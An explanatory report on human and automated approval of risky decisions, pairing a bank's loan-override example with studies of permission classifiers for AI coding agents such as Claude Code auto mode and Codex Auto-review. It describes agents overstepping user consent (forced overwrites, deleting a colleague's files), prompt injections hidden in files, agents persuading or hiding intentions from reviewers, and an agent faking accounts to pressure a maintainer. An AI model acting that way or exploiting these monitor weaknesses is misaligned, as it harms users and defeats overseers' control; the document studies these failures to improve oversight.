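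The enforcement point in the lending system checks each new request against an approval credential for that exact request, and it doesn't use the override history as an input. Even if Ben approved an identical loan yesterday, today's application has a different number and therefore a different hash, so yesterday's credential doesn't match it. Each credential also works only once, so yesterday's can't be used to release a second payment.

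To save Ben's time, a designer might let the software approve any request that closely resembles an approved one, for example one with the same kind of evidence and a score no more than five points lower. Ben's approval at 648 would then allow a loan at 643, which would allow one at 638, and after ten steps the bank would be lending to people with scores of 598, though nobody there had decided to do so. Comparing new requests only with those that a person approved would stop the drift at 643, but Ben's decision about one applicant would still become a rule for everyone with the same kind of evidence and a score between 643 and 648.

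If the bank wants such a rule, it can make one openly. Someone with authority over the lending policy proposes a standing exception, for example that applicants with 640 to 659 points may borrow up to $15,000 if a former creditor confirms its mistake by phone. The people responsible for rule changes approve the exception with an end date, and it becomes part of policy 15. The system then applies policy 15, and nobody needs to cite Ben's old decisions. The bank should count loans made under the exception separately from individual overrides, for the same reasons that apply to the furniture store's customers.

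The history is good evidence for that discussion, but it is biased. Each of the forty approved applicants had an officer willing to argue for them and letters that convinced a second officer. A standing exception would also admit people whom neither officer would have supported, and forgers would learn from it exactly what the bank wants to see. The bank made the forty loans before anyone had that information, so they may have a better repayment record than the next forty.

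A serious objection to treating every case afresh is that it can be unfair to applicants. Ben might approve one on the strength of a creditor's letter and refuse another whose letter is just as good. Courts follow precedent partly to prevent this. The bank can address the problem without making precedents binding by having the software prompt Ben to explain any decision that differs from those in the most similar cases. The prompt should appear for both approvals and refusals, because if only refusals needed an explanation, approving would be less work.

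### Approval-shaped evidence

Automated reviewers also mistake past approvals for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's test of the first version, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

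In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared code history, but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite that the user had never mentioned. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence". Once the classifier finds it, it doesn't check whether the user agreed to everything the action would affect.

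This happened even though the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions further but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An override history consists largely of past approvals, which a reviewer could mistake for approval of the current request. A bank that gives its automated reviewer forty approved requests should expect some of the mistakes seen in Anthropic's test, although that test concerned approvals within a single session, not a long record of other people's cases. The bank can reduce the danger by having an ordinary program check what each approval covers. The program can determine whether Ben approved application 5127 for $12,000 by comparing fields, a task at which a language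 model has no advantage. The model can then assess the evidence, where its ability to read letters is useful.

#### What the classifier sees

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent tries to run, but removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages.

The system removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly agreed to it earlier, or that a file certainly belongs to the agent, and a classifier that reads this may believe it. The system also removes tool results, because an outsider can hide instructions in them. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website "for validation", the classifier sees only a command that sends passwords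 to a stranger, which is enough reason to block it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When given the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on the 52 real cases, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's view of events more influence. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because its input no longer included their requests.

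If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the restricted view keeps the classifier from determining whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The restriction also doesn't prevent the most common mistake, because "clean up the PR" and the earlier approval both come from the user and remain in view.

A bank can copy only part of this design. It can keep Ann's arguments from its automated reviewer, so that a well-written request has no advantage over a clumsy one. But it can't withhold the creditor's letter, because the case for the loan depends on it. Since the letter comes from outside the bank, someone could plant an instruction in it. The bank could have a separate model with no permissions read the letter and answer a fixed question, as Eisenach and colleagues describe, and pass only the answer to the reviewer.

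### Approvals that one agent passes to another

Sometimes an agent cannot see any approval and has only another agent's report that somebody gave one. Manji's sessions were in this position when they submitted decisions Manji had made elsewhere.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published principles for its models, covers part of this problem. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on, such as the company that deploys it and the user, from everything else Claude reads. When one copy of Claude directs others, it takes the role of the company or user for them. It should treat whatever they send back as information, even when that includes instructions.

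Under these rules, if a subordinate agent tells the agent in charge that Ben has approved a deletion, the agent in charge has received a report, which may be wrong. If the agent in charge tells a subordinate the same thing, the subordinate has less reason to doubt it, because it normally follows that agent's instructions. Another rule in the constitution supports caution. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the company, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's authority unless something verifies it. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more careful behaviour, but an approval does the opposite by permitting something otherwise off limits. Askell and colleagues expect to give more detailed guidance on work that involves several agents.

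OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its Chain of Command gives every instruction an authority level based on who gave it, so that a model can decide which to follow when instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. This ranking can't establish whether Ben approved anything, because a party authorized to instruct the model can still pass on a false report.

In auto mode, when one agent hands work to another, a classifier first checks whether the user wanted that work done. This check must happen at the handoff because the second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so every task looks authorised from then on. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case hidden instructions in something it read took it over. The classifier can refuse the work at the first check, but at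 the second it can only attach a warning to the results, which the agent in charge still receives.

Both companies' principles guide what a model does, but a model might not follow them, so the bank shouldn't need to rely on them for a loan. An agent can carry Ben's approval credential to the lending system as a courier carries a sealed letter. The lending system checks the signature and the hash, and what the agent says about Ben doesn't affect the result.

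### How the history affects human judgement

Ben may know that forty past approvals don't authorise the next loan and still let them influence him too much. One form of this is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll a pair of dice loaded to show either 3 or 9. The participants then said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the number they had rolled, and chose a sentence. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 chose about five. The study was small, but anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology.

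The participants could see that the dice had nothing to do with the case. A past override seems relevant, so it is likely to influence reviewers at least as much, and that influence is harder to call a mistake. If the last five approved loans were each for $15,000, a request for $12,000 may seem modest even if the applicant can afford only $8,000.

Earlier decisions can also push people toward the opposite decision. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires were more likely to refuse a case if they had just approved one, whatever the new case's merits. The researchers think people expect a mixture of approvals and refusals and become suspicious of a long run of either. The effect was stronger after longer runs, and when people had less incentive to be accurate.

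Those decisions were each person's own, made in sequence, but a display of colleagues' five latest decisions invites the same reasoning. If officers approve 80% of requests, five approvals in a row will appear about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Ben can learn almost nothing about the sixth request from such a run, whether he takes it as encouragement to approve or as a sign that a refusal is due.

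#### Deciding before looking

One remedy is to show Ben the case first. He reads the request and the letter, records a provisional decision with a reason, and only then sees the history. He can change his mind, and the software keeps both decisions.

Research on advice provides some evidence for this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made participants think before they saw the advice, for example by asking for their own choice first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so Ben may not like the extra step either.

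Keeping both decisions also lets the bank measure how much its override history influences reviewers. Suppose Ben changes his mind in 30 of 200 cases, and 27 of those changes move him towards the bank's past decisions. He could be learning from his colleagues or copying them, and an auditor can find out which by reading the 27 files. If he never changes his mind, either reading the history is a waste of his time or he has started entering his first view without thinking.

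#### Outcomes and denominators

Ben learns very little from the statement "The bank has approved forty of these." He also needs to know how many requests there were, how many of the loans are old enough to judge, and how those loans turned out.

Suppose officers made 52 requests of this kind in two years, and the bank approved 40 and refused 12. Two of the 40 borrowers have defaulted, a rate of 5%. That rate may understate the risk, because 15 of the loans are less than a year old and have had little time to default. Both defaults were among the 25 older loans, a rate of 8%. Even that figure is rough, since two defaults in 25 loans are compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 2% to 25%.

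The bank will never know whether the 12 refused applicants would have repaid, so the history shows defaults but not whether Ben's colleagues were too strict. A display that lists only defaults will therefore make reviewers more cautious than the evidence justifies.

### Override rates

A bank can also calculate low-side and high-side override rates. The low-side rate is the share of applicants scoring below the cut-off who received credit, and the high-side rate is the share scoring above it whom the bank declined.

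Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year. Of the 6,000 who score 660 or more, officers decline 300, so the high-side rate is 300/6,000, or 5%. Of the 4,000 who score below 660, officers approve 120, so the low-side rate is 120/4,000, or 3%.

Other denominators give different percentages for the same year. The 120 overrides are about 2% of the bank's 5,820 loans. If officers requested 150 low-side overrides, the second officers approved 80% of them. The bank could accurately report either that it overrides 3% of refusals or that approvers accept 80% of requests, but only the second figure would prompt a reader to ask whether the approvers ever say no.

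Override rates measure how often staff depart from the system, but not whether they were right to do so. The 120 applicants might all have had excellent letters, or they might all have been friends of the loan officers. A low rate doesn't prove that the system is good either, because staff may be afraid to override it, as naviHealth's allegedly were.

A falling override rate can mean that the bank has become less strict. Suppose officers make 120 overrides among 4,000 applicants below the cut-off, a rate of 3%. Of these applicants, 1,000 have scores between 640 and 659, and they receive 80 of the overrides. If the bank lowers its cut-off to 640, it will lend to all 1,000 automatically. Officers who make the same decisions as before will then make 40 overrides among the remaining 3,000 applicants, a rate of 1.3%. A reviewer who sees only the two rates could conclude that the bank relies less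 on officers' judgement, so the policy version has to appear next to the rate.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. If one branch approves 110 of its 3,000 low-scoring applicants and another approves 10 of its 1,000, their rates are 3.7% and 1%, but the bank's overall rate is still 3%. The second branch may see weaker evidence, or its officers may not ask for letters or may ask only some kinds of customers for them. An auditor can use the rates to decide which branches to examine, but has to read the files to find the cause.

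Bank supervisors treat override rates as a reason to investigate. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to track both the number of overrides and how they perform. The agencies wrote that a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision, as are overrides that consistently improve on the model.

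### A display for the lending case

When Ben opens Ann's request, he sees only the upper part of this display, which ends where he enters his own first view. The rest appears after he has recorded that view. The software fills in the current request from the stored record that his approval would cover, and the history from a copy he cannot edit. It also hides other applicants' names.

| Part | What Ben sees |
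|---|---|
| System's decision | Declined: 648 points, cut-off 660 (model 3.2, policy 14) |
| Request | $12,000 on application 5127, from Ann |
| Reason | A former creditor reports that it caused the default by mistake |
| Evidence | Creditor's letter, opened; creditor confirmed it by phone, using a number from a public register |
| Ben's first view | Approve, because the creditor confirmed the mistake |
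| *Similar requests* | *Creditors' letters, 640 to 659 points, last two years* |
| Decisions | 52 requests: 40 approved, 12 refused |
| Outcomes after a year | 25 loans old enough to judge: 23 in good standing, 2 in default |
| Not yet known | 15 approved loans are too recent; nobody knows how the 12 refused applicants would have done |
| For comparison | 30 defaults among 600 automatic loans at 660 to 679 points (5%) |
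| Usual reason for refusal | In 7 of the 12 cases, the creditor did not confirm the letter |
| All low-side overrides | 120 of 4,000 applicants last year (3%), under policy 14 |
| Completeness | 120 loans below the cut-off, 120 matching approvals; no gaps in the request numbers |
| Approvals for this request | None. Past approvals do not count |
| Ben's options | Approve $12,000 for application 5127, refuse, or ask for more evidence |

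## How well human and automated approvers perform

Even with that display, Ben can approve a harmful request or refuse a good one. A bank therefore needs to know both an approver's miss rate and the false-block rate, which is the share of good requests the approver refuses. Most of the recent measurements come from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens of permission prompts a day.

### People who approve an agent's commands

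In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automated classifier, the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision to change the default. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

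The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this overlap:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier approved it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

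Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many, would produce this pattern. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

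Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted. A developer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either kind of approver would have blocked harmless ones. Still, the gap is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it for commands that are obviously dangerous from their text.

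#### What users do in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, although a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for a small change.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

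In CodeReport Global's survey of 203 coding agent users, *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than preference. A tool that learns from these approvals to stop asking may therefore remove checks that users never chose to give up.

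Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

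Unlike the experiment, these sessions involve real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have given the agent safer tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode, that mode will seem safer than it is.

### Automated approvers

Codex has a separate reviewing agent, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative count, 720 actions reached Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. It also approved 99.1% of a set of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. This figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks requests that users approve. It is weak evidence of safety, since users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

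Trębacz and colleagues generated artificial cases to test safety. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories, such as stealing passwords. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

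Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is no guarantee and note that it judges an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. An agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, also describes how a user can override a denial. The user selects the denied action and approves one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users waive that kind of denial. A company can set the policy for its employees, so it can limit their authority to override denials.

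OpenAI has revised Auto-review since the April results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that by October, Auto-review was mandatory for internal use of Codex and also blocked attempts to disable monitoring.

#### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products, using versions from July 2026 and running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. With approval checks off, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. Claude Code's result is mostly due to the models that do the work, so the test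 provides little evidence about its approver.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer Auto-review shortly before these results came out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, would like more independent confirmation. In another test for Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

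Results are much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, a user asks the agent to remove outdated experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the automated approver allowed it.

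The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an earlier version of auto mode in April. That version missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

| Approver | Cases | Miss rate | False-block rate |
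|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 86% | Not reported |
| Claude Code | The same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex | Artificial cases of overreach | 10% | 1%, on requests users had approved |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Ambiguous tasks | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Ambiguous tasks | 80% | 31% |

The last three rows come from Yang and colleagues. Each approver judged its own agent's proposals, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, so the rows are not a ranking of the products. Within each product, the approver was not detectably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

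A stronger model didn't solve the problem, because the approvers usually weren't given the relevant rule. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned it. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, such as a statement that the agent may delete only files that belong to the user and to one project. On the same actions, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code, and 20% to 26% for Codex in two runs. The false-block rates fell to 2% or 3%.

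Some of the remaining misses came from how the approvers used the information they had. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In most of these cases, it cited the limited damage the action could do, using an assessment of risk in place of permission.

Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so these results are for users who state their limits perfectly. They also didn't test people. Users know what they meant, so one who reads the prompt may notice a colleague's name on a file and know that it should stay, but users often don't read the prompt. The automated approvers are good at recognising a dangerous command but can't know what the user left unsaid.

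### When dangerous actions are rare

If dangerous actions are rare enough, most of the actions that even an accurate approver blocks are harmless. In Anthropic's earlier test, its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If an agent took 10,000 actions and 10 of them were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and about 8 dangerous ones. Only about one block in six would stop a dangerous action, and about two dangerous actions would go through.

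The result depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous in the first place:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous share of all blocks | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 17% | 2 |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 68% | 17 |

Given the uncertainty in the 17%, the true number blocked in the middle row could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 9.

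In that row, the classifier approves 99.5% of all actions. An approver who never read anything would approve 100%, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of either care or carelessness. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, users who approve 97% of prompts are refusing far more often than the danger requires, and may still be refusing the wrong ones.

The example also suggests that human attention is better spent on the actions the classifier blocks. About one in six of the 48 blocked actions is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all 10,000. But a person who reviews only blocked actions will not see the two dangerous ones that the classifier approved, so the company also has to check a random sample of approved actions.

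### Overriding decisions about people

When a loan officer or a judge departs from a system's recommendation, there is no known correct decision to compare theirs against. The outcome needed to evaluate the decision may also be missing. Nobody learns whether a defendant jailed until trial would have returned to court if released, or whether an applicant refused a loan would have repaid it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Judges receive cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. What happens after lenient judges release people therefore helps to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained. They used these estimates to compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm's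 choices.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. A bank that looked only at the average override would conclude that officers shouldn't have the power to override, and would lose the benefit of the few who use it well.

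*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriting with an algorithm in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The gap was largest for risky and complicated loans, which banks tend to send to a person. The experiment didn't test how well loan officers would do if they overrode the algorithm only occasionally.

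*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more favourable result from a child abuse hotline, where a technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could judge each case independently using details from the call.

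Doctors can give an AI's advice too little weight or too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't do so consistently, partly because radiologists gave them too little weight. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model and, for one group, planted errors in half of the cases. That group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the group given correct advice, even though all the doctors had trained in using AI.

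#### Private information and inconsistency

A person's override can improve on a system's decision if it rests on private information (relevant facts the system didn't have), such as a letter from a creditor. But people are inconsistent and may decide the same case differently on another day. Because most of the system's decisions were already right, the harm from this inconsistency can outweigh the benefit of the private information.

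Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank's system declines 100 applicants and should have approved 10 of them. A consistent officer reads the letters, approves 8 of those 10, and wrongly approves 2 of the other 90. That leaves 4 mistakes instead of 10, because 2 deserving applicants still go without a loan and 2 undeserving ones get one.

A second officer reads the same letters, so has the same private information as the first, and makes the same 10 overrides. But this officer also approves nine of the remaining 90 applicants because they were pleasant or it was late in the day. Nearly all nine of those loans are mistakes, since only two of the 90 applicants deserved one. The bank now has about 13 mistakes, three more than if nobody had overridden anything.

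Overrides can help less when the system is better. If only 3 of the 100 refusals are wrong, even the consistent officer, with the same rates of success and error, still leaves the bank with about three mistakes. A bank should therefore measure its officers again whenever it replaces its model. It should also require them to state the fact the system lacked, such as "creditor confirmed its mistake", and not accept a reason like "good impression".

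#### Green's critique

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do this job, and that the policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employees who were supposed to catch the errors.

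Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency goes ahead. This would change the burden of proof in the laws on automated decisions, which mostly require a competent reviewer but not evidence that such reviewers catch errors.

The child welfare study is evidence against the strongest reading of Green's claim, since the workers noticed bad recommendations. It is compatible with his proposal, because the agency could have cited the study as its evidence. If an agency can't find a form of review that works, Green would have it reconsider using the algorithm rather than leave decisions to the software.

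### What makes review work

#### Fewer and larger decisions

Plan-level approval, in which a person approves a plan instead of each step, reduces the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give the reviewer some of the richest information, but most products still require approval for one raw command at a time.

However, a plan has to state its limits. "Remove the old files" is a single decision, but it doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete. Yang and colleagues repeated all 128 tasks on each of the three products, this time adding a sentence to the request that stated the limits. No agent proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs, which removed the need for many later refusals. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

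Larger decisions also make each mistake more serious. A bank might let Ben approve a batch of 50 loans that meet a stated condition, but if he gets the condition wrong, all 50 approvals are wrong. The software has to check that every loan in the batch meets the condition, and it should return any that doesn't to him separately.

#### Evidence the requester did not write

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

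Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays:

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

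The last display would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. A separate program supplies these facts by recording what the agent does, and it never relies on the agent's own account. Most of the improvement comes from giving approvers more information. The further gain from organising that information is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the improvement over the full log was 7.9 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on several steps, approvers let through 7 of 30 with each display.

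The same approach can help automated approvers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives its approver a short report of what a command does in a sandbox. In one case, the user asked an agent to run a tool that deploys a project. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The report showed the overwritten file, so an approver with the report could block the command without understanding the tool. Yang and colleagues similarly found that once the limits were explicit, showing approvers what the agent's earlier commands had returned cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% across the model settings they tested. Withholding that material, as Claude Code does to protect its classifier from hidden instructions, can therefore lead to more misses.

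Requesters can also fabricate support for a request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in a test it ran in July 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

#### Time

In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the best display took about twice as long as those with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, which few developers would tolerate, while 10 would take under six minutes. Reducing the number of decisions therefore makes careful review practical.

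Organisations can also cut review time deliberately. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says Anthropic's team aims for the least human review that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. This works for faults that soon become visible. A bank that cut its review of overrides this way might see no problem for a year, until borrowers began to default.

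#### Test cases with known answers

A bank can measure its approvers by occasionally adding a request whose right answer it already knows, such as a loan application supported by a letter that the audit department forged. Anthropic did essentially this in its experiment. If Ben approves 10 of 50 requests that he should refuse, his estimated miss rate is 20%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%. The bank should also include good requests, or it will reward officers for refusing everything.

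Test cases may make reviewers more alert as well. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target in images resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Half of the requests shown to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were harmful, which may partly explain why they blocked 45% of the harmful ones even with the short description, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of commands that were more obviously dangerous.

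The executor must refuse to act on a test request even if Ben approves it, and the bank has to keep these requests out of the override history that other reviewers see. Ben should know that tests happen, but not when. Automated approvers need the same tests after every change to the model or its instructions. The tests should include both ambiguous requests and obviously dangerous ones, because an approver can do well on one kind and badly on the other, as Claude Code's approver did.
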